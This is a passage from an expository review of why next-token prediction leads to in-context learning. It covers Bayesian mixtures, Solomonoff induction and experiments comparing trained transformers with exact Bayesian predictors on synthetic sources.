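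The condition can fail when some rivals are very close to the true concept, as when concepts vary continuously. But a close rival makes similar predictions, so confusing the two adds little error. Xie and colleagues prove that in this case the error above the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves a related result, that the posterior concentrates on the true task at a rate that depends on the training distribution.

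To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers (the type of network used in GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward). They then tested both on prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length.

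In-context learning depended on training with a mixture of concepts. When the training data came from only one concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when tokens in the training data followed one another at random, with every transition possible. So the training documents had to contain tokens that shared a concept the networks could infer, rather than just varied token sequences.

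The networks behaved less regularly than the theorem predicts. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some versions of the dataset, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format initially interfered with the networks' predictions.

### Why the loss falls along a sequence

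In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argued that in-context learning needs no special explanation, and called it "a mathematically inevitable consequence" of successful training. The lowest possible loss at any position is the entropy of that token given all the earlier ones. If the source's statistics are the same at every position, this entropy cannot rise as the context gets longer, because a predictor could always ignore the extra tokens. An optimal model must therefore predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, on average.

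This is a looser sense of in-context learning than picking up a task from examples, since any improvement from context counts. The amount of improvement depends on the source. Context doesn't help predict the flips of a single biased coin. If a source never emits two 1s in a row but is otherwise random, one token of context gives all the improvement possible. Predictions can keep improving for much longer when the training data come from several distinct sources and each sequence comes from only one of them, so that no single sequence represents the whole. Riechers and colleagues call such data non-ergodic and give text scraped from the internet as an obvious case.

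One of their examples mixes two sources of mostly meaningless filler. In one source, "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley", and in the other by "Wonka". The first surname in a sequence adds one bit of loss, because both names are equally likely, and after that an optimal predictor gets the surname right every time. The entire bit allowed by the bound comes from a single token, whereas with the two coins it is spread over many flips. A transformer and a recurrent network (one that, like an LSTM, reads tokens in order) reached almost the same loss at every position. Riechers and colleagues attribute the transformer's success to induction heads, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. They say that the recurrent network cannot implement this mechanism, so it must have found another. The objective therefore determined how the loss fell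 along the sequence, but not which mechanism the network used.

They also trained transformers on sequences from N coins, with the probabilities of heads evenly spaced between 0 and 1. As N grows, the best prediction after h heads in ℓ flips approaches (h + 1) / (ℓ + 2). Averaged over all the coins, the loss in excess of a predictor that knows the coin is then about

1 / (2ℓ) nats per flip

when ℓ is large. That is a power law. It comes to about 0.005 nats after 100 flips and half as much after 200. The transformers' measured losses approached the predicted curves as training went on.

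The bound of log₂(1/w) bits is useless when the prior is spread over infinitely many coins so that each has zero weight. Adding up 1/(2ℓ) shows that the total extra loss then grows without limit, but only by about half a bit each time the sequence doubles in length. It keeps growing because more flips can always reveal the coin's bias a little more precisely.

### When examples mislead

As the best predictor sees more data, its expected loss falls on average over the sources, but it can rise for a particular source. Suppose the source is equally likely to be any of three coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and is in fact the fair one. Before any flips, the best predictor assigns heads the correct probability, 0.5. After one head, it assigns 0.583, and its expected loss on the next flip rises from 1 bit to 1.02 bits. Riechers and colleagues found this initial rise in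 trained transformers too.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) offers a similar explanation for why a large language model sometimes gets worse with a few examples and then improves with more. It analyses an optimal predictor trained on clusters of related tasks, where each task is a linear function with some noise. A few examples mainly change the probabilities the predictor assigns to the clusters, and may favour the wrong one. With many examples, the predictor also adjusts its estimate of the task within each cluster, so it can learn a function that was rare in training.

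The same analysis explains why language models often do well even when the answers in the prompt are random. The questions alone may be enough for the model to identify a familiar task. If so, a model given a long enough prompt should eventually learn the wrong answers and perform worse. Lin and Lee predicted this decline and then observed it in several large models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

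A prompt that is typical of a task is not always the best way to elicit it. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, consider a predictor trained on flips of two equally likely coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.7. Seven heads in ten flips is typical of the 0.7 coin and raises the odds of that coin to about 340 to 1. Ten heads in a row raise them to about 276,000 to 1, although the 0.7 coin would rarely produce such a run. The predictor uses the prompt as evidence of which coin is being flipped, and what that evidence supports depends on the alternatives in the training mixture.

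Wenliang and colleagues found something similar when the hidden cause was a player's skill. They trained predictors on records of players with different abilities choosing between two slot machines, then looked for short prompts that would make the predictors play well. Demonstrations by the expert player worked less well than the best prompts, and even less well than a handwritten prompt that kept choosing the machine that was paying out. So if a model is trained on both good and bad work, prompting it with an example of good work doesn't necessarily produce the best work it could imitate.

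### What the derivation assumes

The theorem describes a model at the exact optimum. According to Genewein and colleagues, reaching it requires that some setting of the weights represent the Bayesian answer and that training find that setting. Small networks come very close on simple problems, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian ideal. But a model can be close on average and far off on rare prompts, because the average excess loss weights each prompt by how often it occurs. If a model's average excess is 0.01 bits per document, its average excess after an opening that begins one document in a million could be as high as 10,000 bits per document.

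GINC illustrates the problem because its prompts join examples in ways that are improbable in training. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 81% of the longest prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Networks with almost equal loss could therefore differ widely on the kind of prompt the theory was meant to explain.

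The theorem also requires the training distribution to include the cause that generated the prompt. Suppose a predictor trained on the 0.8 and 0.2 coins is given flips of a fair coin. Chance will put either heads or tails ahead, usually by a growing margin, so the predictor will usually become almost certain of one coin or the other. In the long run it loses about 0.32 bits per flip compared with a predictor that always assigns heads a probability of 0.5. Bayesian averaging is worse here than ignoring the evidence, because evidence cannot favour a cause that is not in the mixture. Xie and colleagues' transformers likewise failed on prompts from five concepts absent from their training data.

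The mismatch is milder when the task is familiar but the inputs are unusual. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), summarising Wakayama and Suzuki's results, reports that the trained model then approximates the Bayesian answer less well, and that this error grows with the distance between the training and test input distributions.

The derivation assumes a particular division into causes, although the data may be compatible with several. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, give each document a hidden context that combines with rules shared by all documents. They note that different pairs of rules and contexts can produce the same distribution over text. For example, if documents are at most three flips long, an equal mixture of the 0.8 and 0.2 coins produces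 the same distribution as a mixture in which 64% of coins are fair, 18% always land heads and 18% always land tails. The two mixtures produce different distributions over documents of four flips.

Sometimes even endless documents wouldn't show whether a hidden cause produced them. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After h red balls in ℓ draws, the probability that the next is red is (h + 1) / (ℓ + 2). This is also the best prediction of heads after h heads in ℓ flips of a coin whose bias was chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The two processes therefore produce sequences with the same distribution, even though the coin has a fixed hidden bias and the urn's probabilities depend only on the balls drawn so far. A predictor that keeps track of h and ℓ can be optimal for both.

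## Mixtures over all programs and the preference for short explanations

The compression argument leaves open how to count the bits in a model, and the Bayesian argument leaves open which causes to include and how much prior weight to give each one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff answered both questions by treating every computer program as a possible cause and halving a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. In the long run, his predictor does almost as well as possible on any source that a computer could simulate. But no computer can run the predictor, and researchers disagree about how closely a trained language model resembles it.

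### The shortest program

Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, for the same reason that no compressor can shorten every file.

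A source μ also has a complexity, K(μ), which Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, defines as the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities to any requested precision. For the ice-cream diary, that program needs only a few probabilities and the rule for combining them, so its length doesn't depend on how long the diary is.

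### Feeding coin flips to a computer

Mazor and colleagues turned a compressor into a predictor by feeding random coin flips to its decompressor. Solomonoff's mixture results from feeding the flips to a universal computer instead. The flips spell out a particular program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so the probability that the output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. (Each program ends at the last bit the computer has to read in order to print x, so none counts twice.) The probability of a next token t is M of x followed by t, divided by M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so these probabilities can add up to less than 1 and need rescaling.

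The Bayesian and compression arguments both apply to M. It is a Bayesian mixture in which every program is a possible hidden cause. The shortest program for x contributes one term to the sum, so encoding x with the mixture takes at most a small constant more bits than the length of that program. A program may also keep reading coin flips as it runs, so the mixture covers random sources such as the diary as well as fixed sequences.

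Suppose the data are the even numbers in order. One program prints even numbers forever, while another prints them up to the billionth and then prints only sevens. If the switch takes 40 extra bits to specify, the switching program starts with about a trillionth of the other's weight. The first billion numbers don't change that ratio, because both programs predict them perfectly. The mixture gives a higher probability to the pattern continuing only because the program that continues it is shorter.

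### A bound for every computable source

In any Bayesian mixture, the total excess loss on a source with prior weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits. In Solomonoff's mixture, a source μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so

total excess loss ≤ K(μ) + a constant

where the constant depends on the computer U but not on the data. If the shortest program for a source is 8,000 bits long, or one kilobyte, and the constant is small, the excess loss averages at most about 0.008 bits per token over a million tokens.

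Solomonoff also showed that the expected squared differences between the mixture's next-token probabilities and the true ones sum to at most K(μ) ln 2 over an infinite sequence, so they too must shrink towards zero.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes the case without randomness, in which a program of N bits produces the whole sequence. The mixture makes fewer than N errors, and after the last one its top-ranked symbol is always right, though that symbol's probability may never quite reach 1. The number of errors is limited because the total loss can't exceed about N bits, and each error adds at least one bit, since the right symbol had at most half of the probability.

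This is the strongest form of the claim that good prediction finds the process behind the data, because nobody has to list the candidate processes in advance. A mixture of the 0.8 and 0.2 coins keeps losing bits on a fair coin because it doesn't include one, whereas Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable process. The theorem therefore also applies to human text if a computer could in principle simulate the people who write it.

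But the theorem guarantees only that the predictions converge, not that the mixture identifies the true program. The urn from the previous section and the coin whose bias was chosen at random make identical predictions, so no data can change the odds between them, which depend only on the lengths of their programs. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that the guarantee also holds only on average over sequences from the source.

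Even when the true program fits the data better, the preference for short programs can delay the mixture's shift towards it. Ignoring the weather in the ice-cream diary adds only about 0.0002 bits a day to the loss. If the program with hidden weather is 100 bits longer than one that just states the long-run frequencies, the mixture will typically give more weight to the simpler, false program for about 500,000 days, or nearly 1,400 years.

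### Sutskever's argument about shared structure

In 2023 Sutskever gave a talk at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* describes it as an attempt to explain learning from unlabelled data rigorously, through compression. The puzzle was why success at the objective developers optimise, such as predicting text, should help with the one they care about, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

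Sutskever considered compressing two datasets, X and Y, as a single file. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten its code for Y. Suppose X is web text that compresses to 1,000,000 bits alone, and Y is a set of labelled reviews that compresses to 10,000. If the two together compress to 1,006,000 bits, the compressor has found 4,000 bits of shared structure, and Y takes only 6,000 bits once X is available.

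The ideal compressor would find essentially all of that structure. The shortest program for a file can't be much longer than the file's gzip version plus the gzip decompressor, because the two together are a program that prints the file. The same is true of any other compressor, as long as the length of its decompressor is counted. Sutskever concluded that no other method would get appreciably more help from X than the ideal compressor does. The unlabelled data might still be useless for Y, in which case no method could benefit from them.

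He then compared this ideal with neural networks. A network is a small computer whose weights determine what it computes, so gradient descent over the weights is a kind of search over programs with limited memory and running time. Larger networks should therefore come closer to the ideal compressor. Sutskever acknowledged that the argument was not fully rigorous. He took his evidence from images because he thought the behavior of GPT models had simpler explanations. In 2020, OpenAI had trained a network to predict images pixel by pixel. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier using its activations identified what the images showed more accurately.

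The argument about X and Y is sound for an ideal compressor. The harder part is whether gradient descent on a transformer resembles one.

### Problems with the analogy

No one can compute Solomonoff's mixture. A researcher could run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that print x, which would give a lower bound on M(x). But Chedid explains that no general method can determine whether the remaining programs will eventually print x or run forever. The gap between the lower bound and M(x) therefore can't be determined in general.

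The mixture also depends on the choice of computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so complexities measured on the two differ by at most the length of an interpreter. If that length is 10,000 bits, the difference adds at most 0.01 bits per token over a million tokens. But for a prompt of a few dozen tokens, it could reverse any preference between explanations, because an explanation that takes pages of code on one computer may be a single built-in instruction on another.

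Program length also ignores running time. A few lines of code can factor any number by trying every divisor, and they count as a short explanation even if they would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. A transformer passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that imitating programs that run for s steps could naively require a network s layers deep, although transformers can find shortcuts, and writing out intermediate reasoning lets them perform more steps in sequence. Complexity measures that limit running time therefore fit transformers better.

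An experiment in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* also gives direct evidence that gradient descent can miss short programs. A two-part code includes a description of the model as well as the data, but the next-token loss leaves out the model's description. The paper proves that training objectives for transformers can include this description and, as the available resources grow, compress any dataset as well as possible to within a constant. On an algorithmic task, one such objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

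*Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts another objection, raised at Sutskever's talk. The order of the data affects what a network learns, but it barely affects Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can swap two files. Grau-Moya and colleagues, however, cite evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Training may therefore start with a preference for simplicity that doesn't come from the loss.

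### Networks trained on random programs

In Sutskever's analogy, the program is the trained network. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used programs as the hidden causes of the training data, which the network learns to average over. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long, without giving the networks the programs.

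The derivation in the previous section implies that the best predictor of these outputs is the Bayesian mixture of the programs that produced them. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this mixture approaches a rescaled version of Solomonoff's mixture as the limits on program length, running time and output length rise. The usual assumptions are that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, and they call these assumptions "unrealistic".

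Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the mixture still covers every computable source when the sampling favours some programs, provided that every program keeps a nonzero probability. In their programming language, a better sampling method raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

Larger networks had lower losses, and all the architectures beat a benchmark computed from the prior probability of the program that generated each output, even though the networks were not given the program. But the benchmark is loose. It counts only that one program, while the mixture adds up the weights of all programs that print the same output, so a network can beat the benchmark and still perform much worse than the mixture.

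Transformers trained on program outputs were also somewhat more accurate than random guessing on 15 other algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers failed, while LSTMs did better. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes the failure to the way the transformers encoded position. An exact Bayesian predictor would not fail on longer sequences, so the result shows that a network can learn to predict accurately at one length without learning a procedure that works at any length.

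These experiments used artificial data, and a random program is extremely unlikely to print a chess game or a Shakespeare play. Genewein and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that large, varied collections of human text can replace random programs, as a heavily biased but approximately universal sample. They also say that the gap between trained models and Solomonoff's predictor is "still large today" and will never fully close.

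### What survives approximation

A network's total loss on a source is the sum of the source's entropy, the extra loss of Solomonoff's mixture, and the difference between the network's loss and the mixture's. The bound K(μ) applies only to the mixture's extra loss. As with rare prompts, the difference between the network and the mixture can be small on average but far larger on a particular source.

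Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much larger. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's total loss exceeds the mixture's, averaged over the mixture. On a source with prior weight w, the extra prediction error can be as large as about η/w. For Solomonoff's mixture the total error then has an upper limit of order

K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ))

instead of K(μ) alone. A source with a complexity of only 40 bits has a weight of about one in a trillion. An average shortfall of 0.01 bits therefore allows an error of order ten billion on that source, compared with about 40 for the exact mixture.

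Li and Teng prove that this limit is tight by constructing bad predictors. They take an opening that has probability q under the mixture but that one particular source always produces, and replace the next N predictions with coin flips. This adds at most qN bits to the average loss, so a rarer opening lets them replace more predictions on that source for the same increase in average loss.

The average case is much better. If sources occur as often in testing as in training, the extra error is only of order η. If no source is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the extra error is of order log C + Cη. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks, and that it gives developers a reason to add training data for important but uncommon tasks. The strength of Solomonoff's theorem is that it covers every computable process,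 but a slightly imperfect predictor can lose the guarantee on the very strange ones.

### Do language models weight programs by length?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates his method of induction. For any string x, they build programs that each contain the model, a copy of x compressed by arithmetic coding with the model's predictions, and a random seed for generating a continuation. These programs all print x, so their combined weight is a lower bound on Solomonoff's prior M(x). Lowering the model's loss on x shortens the compressed copy and raises the bound.

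The proof does not limit how far the bound falls below M(x). It also avoids counting the model's weights by building them into the reference computer, though the weights of a model the size of Chinchilla would take more than a trillion bits. When Wan and Mei convert their lower bound back into next-token probabilities, they recover the model's own predictions, but the same calculation would work for a very bad predictor. The proof mainly needed to show that the constructed prior is close to Solomonoff's, but according to Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes this.

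Zenil and colleagues take the opposite view. They accept that a network may learn algorithms internally, but argue that good compression is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" a mixture that weights programs by length. To test this, they compared 26 language models with a simple predictor that estimates each symbol's probability from how often it has appeared so far. If a mixture gives this predictor a weight of one tenth, its total loss on any sequence can exceed the predictor's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The language models predicted sequences made from three digits. After 24 digits, on each model's worst sequence, the best model's loss exceeded the simple predictor's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128.

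The 3.32-bit threshold isn't a fair test of Solomonoff's mixture, though, because Zenil and colleagues chose the weight of one tenth themselves, and even a simple counting program takes far more than 3.32 bits to write on an ordinary computer. The better test is whether the gap stops growing. They followed six models for longer, up to 256 digits. Three settled at a gap of roughly 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture with a smaller weight on the simple predictor would, and the other three kept falling further behind. The tests also ignored the probability that the models gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was up to 83% for one model. Some of the other measurements changed substantially when a space followed each digit.

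Zenil and colleagues favour an explicit search over programs, and they compared this approach with networks trained on prediction. After seeing 16 bits of a sequence, a small transformer trained only on those bits predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy, close to chance. A mixture over a prepared list of 11,250 candidate sequences, which gave more weight to those with shorter programs, reached 65%. The mixture had a large advantage in this comparison because the right answer was always on its list. However, a mixture that gave equal weight to every candidate consistent with the first 16 bits reached 75%, so preferring short programs made the predictions worse in this test.

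## How closely trained networks match the Bayesian answer

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior predictive for ordinary text, so researchers train networks on invented sources that are simple enough to solve and compare the networks' predictions with the exact answer. Small transformers often come within about a hundredth of a bit of the Bayesian answer on these sources. In some cases they deviate from it, and in one such case the deviation makes the network better at new tasks.

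### Sources with a known answer

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such sources "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of their tasks, each sequence has its own secret code, which matches 20 symbols to 20 different outputs. The network receives the code's pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new symbol. Every unused output is equally likely, so after k pairs the best prediction gives each one a probability of 1/(20 − k) and has an entropy of log₂(20 − k) bits. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain and the entropy is 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many for a network to memorise.

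A transformer with 2.67 million parameters made predictions whose entropy was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average. Because different distributions can have the same entropy, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly and found that about 2.7% of the probability was misplaced for new symbols. A multilayer perceptron (a plain network with no attention or memory) had almost the same number of parameters and received the whole sequence at once, but the entropy of its predictions was off by 1.85 bits.

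In a second task, each sequence begins with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states and five visible symbols. The exact answer comes from repeating the ice-cream calculation at every step, updating the probability of each state based on the latest symbol and then using the transition probabilities to predict the next state. The transformer's entropy error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps. At 50 steps it was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as large but still small. Because the error grew smoothly, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a general step-by-step procedure. A version with no attention in its top two layers evidently had not, since its error rose from 0.0016 bits at 20 steps to 1.79 bits at 50.

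The hidden Markov result is weaker evidence about next-token prediction than it looks. The description at the start gave the network the rules of the process, so it didn't have to discover them. Agarwal and colleagues also describe the training target as the next symbol in one place and as the hidden state in another. If the target was the hidden state, the experiment shows that a transformer can learn the calculation when it is trained on the answers, but not whether training it to predict symbols would have been enough.

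They divide Bayesian prediction into three operations. Accumulation means combining evidence about something fixed, such as the secret code. Transport means carrying probabilities forward as a hidden state changes. Binding means looking up an earlier item by its content, which they tested by showing 16 pairs of symbols and then asking for the partner of one of them. The table compares four kinds of network, including Mamba, a recurrent design that decides what to keep in memory according to the input. (The transformer here was not the one tuned for the hidden Markov task, so its error is larger.)

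| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden Markov model: error in bits | Lookup: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

All four networks had the same objective and so the same optimum, which means the differences come from the architectures and how well gradient descent trained them. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the weaker networks could never succeed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, which also used hidden Markov models, LSTMs answered more prompts correctly than transformers did.

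### Choosing between kinds of rule

In those tasks the kind of problem never changes. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the kind of rule uncertain too. Half of its sequences use an arbitrary code on the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half use a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around after 15.

There are only 16 rotations, compared with about 20 trillion arbitrary codes. The first pair always fits some rotation, so it gives no evidence about which kind of code is in use. An arbitrary code would match that rotation on the second pair one time in 15, so a match raises the odds of a rotation to 15 to 1, and a third match raises them to 210 to 1. The mixture therefore shifts weight toward the simpler kind of rule without any explicit penalty for complexity, because the simpler kind spreads its probability over fewer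 codes.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy on this task, and one with 152 million came within 0.005 bits. But when Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and put a key at the start of each one, the small network's error was 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters did hardly better, with an error of 1.17 bits. These networks learned to rule out used outputs but not to recognise rotations.

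Gradient descent did not train the networks to do this, although it would have greatly reduced their loss. On a rotation, a predictor that only rules out used outputs has a total loss of about 44 bits over 15 pairs. The Bayesian mixture loses at most 5 bits, with one for the kind of code and four for the choice among 16 rotations.

Further tests narrowed down the reason. A network trained only to read the key did so perfectly, but one that had to read the key and then add reached 18.6% accuracy. When the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meanings in every sequence, the error fell to 0.009 bits. The error was also 0.009 bits when the meanings changed but the special codes consisted of swaps, in which A maps to B and B maps to A. Recognising a swap requires only finding an earlier pair. Networks could also distinguish swaps from codes that move symbols in cycles of three.

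Even with ordinary numbers, the networks failed to recognise codes that use slightly harder arithmetic, multiplying by one number and then adding another. Their error was about 1.1 bits at both 2.8 million and 25 million parameters. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the longer training or the easier early examples that had helped with rotations, so the networks may still be able to learn these codes.

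### Predicting a network's mistakes

A network and the Bayesian predictor may match on familiar data only because both predict well. It is more informative if the Bayesian predictor also forecasts where the network will go wrong. Feder and Urbanke (2026) made such forecasts in *Learning Source Structure*.

One transformer was trained on coins with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. On 256 flips of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits, so the first network benefited from its narrower prior almost exactly as much as a Bayesian predictor would.

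In a harder test, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own independent Markov chain. After training, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels. A Bayesian predictor based on the original labels decodes each token as the wrong pair, so it can never learn the structure hidden by the shuffle. For one group of sources, they calculated that this error would keep adding 2.237 bits per token to the predictor's loss, however long the sequence was. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. Such a close match would be unlikely if the transformer had just found some other good way to predict the training data.

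When the labels stood for different pairs in each sequence, larger networks matched the exact predictor more closely. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's excess loss was 0.038 bits, compared with 0.124 for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.134 and 0.143, close to the simpler predictor's. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040.

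Dalal and colleagues' networks failed in a similar way. They ruled out outputs that had already been used, which would be correct if every code were arbitrary. In both studies, the networks that missed the full Bayesian answer behaved roughly like Bayesian predictors with a simpler model of the source. Asking whether a network is Bayesian is therefore useful only if one also specifies the hypotheses and the prior.

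### When missing the optimum helps

The choice of prior is central to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and had to predict the sum for the next eight numbers. Raventós and colleagues drew M lists of weights from a Gaussian distribution and trained transformers only on those tasks, with new examples every time. They then tested the networks on new lists from the same Gaussian.

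The training loss was squared error, and its optimum is the average prediction under the posterior. For a predictor that knows the M training tasks, this means estimating the weights as

ŵ = Σ πᵢ wᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero:

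ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs and y the sums. Ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian predictor, but its prior covers every possible list of weights instead of only the M lists used in training.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched the predictor that knows only those tasks, and they did badly on new ones. They became more like ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Further training made the networks more like the first predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above. Above the threshold, they solved new tasks almost optimally, but their training loss was slightly higher than the best available.

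The coin example shows why this departure helps. A predictor that expects only the 0.8 and 0.2 coins becomes confident of one of them when the coin is fair. A predictor that allows any bias loses about 2.3 bits more over 256 flips of the expected coins, because it has more to learn, but about 68 bits less over 256 flips of a fair coin. The training objective counts only the 2.3 bits, since fair coins never appear in training, so following it exactly would give up the much larger benefit on fair coins.

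Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were just remembering the training tasks imprecisely. They compared the transformers with a predictor that replaced each remembered task with a small cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better. In a smaller network, four times as much training did not remove the threshold.

"Non-Bayesian" in their title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. The networks approached the Bayesian answer for the distribution that produced those tasks, which in this case is closer to the underlying process than the training optimum is. Next-token loss alone can't explain this result, because the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks has a lower training loss.

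### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the preference by treating training itself as Bayesian. They consider two candidate predictors: a memorising one, whose prior contains only the training tasks, and a generalising one, whose prior is the distribution that the tasks came from. The network's output is then a weighted average of the two. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

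γ · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_M and L_G are the average training losses of the memorising and generalising predictors. K_M and K_G are their complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. The numbers α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour.

The formula resembles a two-part code, and next-token loss supplies only the first term. Wurgaft and colleagues assume the second term, citing earlier evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

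At the start of training N is small, so the complexity term favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't have to store a list of tasks. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower training loss eventually outweighs its greater complexity. This would explain why networks sometimes learn to handle new tasks and then lose the ability with further training, which researchers call transient generalisation. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and usually reduce its advantage in loss, so the switch to memorising comes later. For example, if 1 − α were one half, doubling the ratio of the complexity difference to the loss difference would mean the switch took four times as much training.

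They tested the account on transformers that predicted draws from urns, solved regression problems like Raventós and colleagues', or classified items. With just three fitted numbers for each set of 11 training runs, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in runs they hadn't used for fitting. For regression it explained 97% of the variance on average, and for urns the rank correlation averaged 0.97. The penalty for complexity was smaller for wider networks, which also memorised more.

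The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, networks only moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, and argue that the apparent threshold is a delay. Under their formula, the delay can be extremely long when the two predictors make nearly the same predictions, so the disagreement may be hard to settle in practice.

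These fits are impressive, but they describe only the networks' outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues did not examine the weights, and a network could follow the formula without containing two separate predictors. They also chose settings where two predictors were enough and fitted the formula only on the training tasks. Text has no obvious list of tasks, so it's unclear what either predictor would be for a large language model.

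### Large language models and the martingale test

Large language models learned from text, so nobody knows the prior that an exact Bayesian version would use. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. The test applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with flips of a coin.

Suppose a Bayesian predictor starts by considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees two heads in three flips. It gives heads a probability of 3/5, or 0.6, on the next flip. The predictor then generates that flip itself and adds it to the record. The generated flip is heads with probability 0.6, which raises the predicted probability of heads to 4/6, and tails with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The average prediction is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

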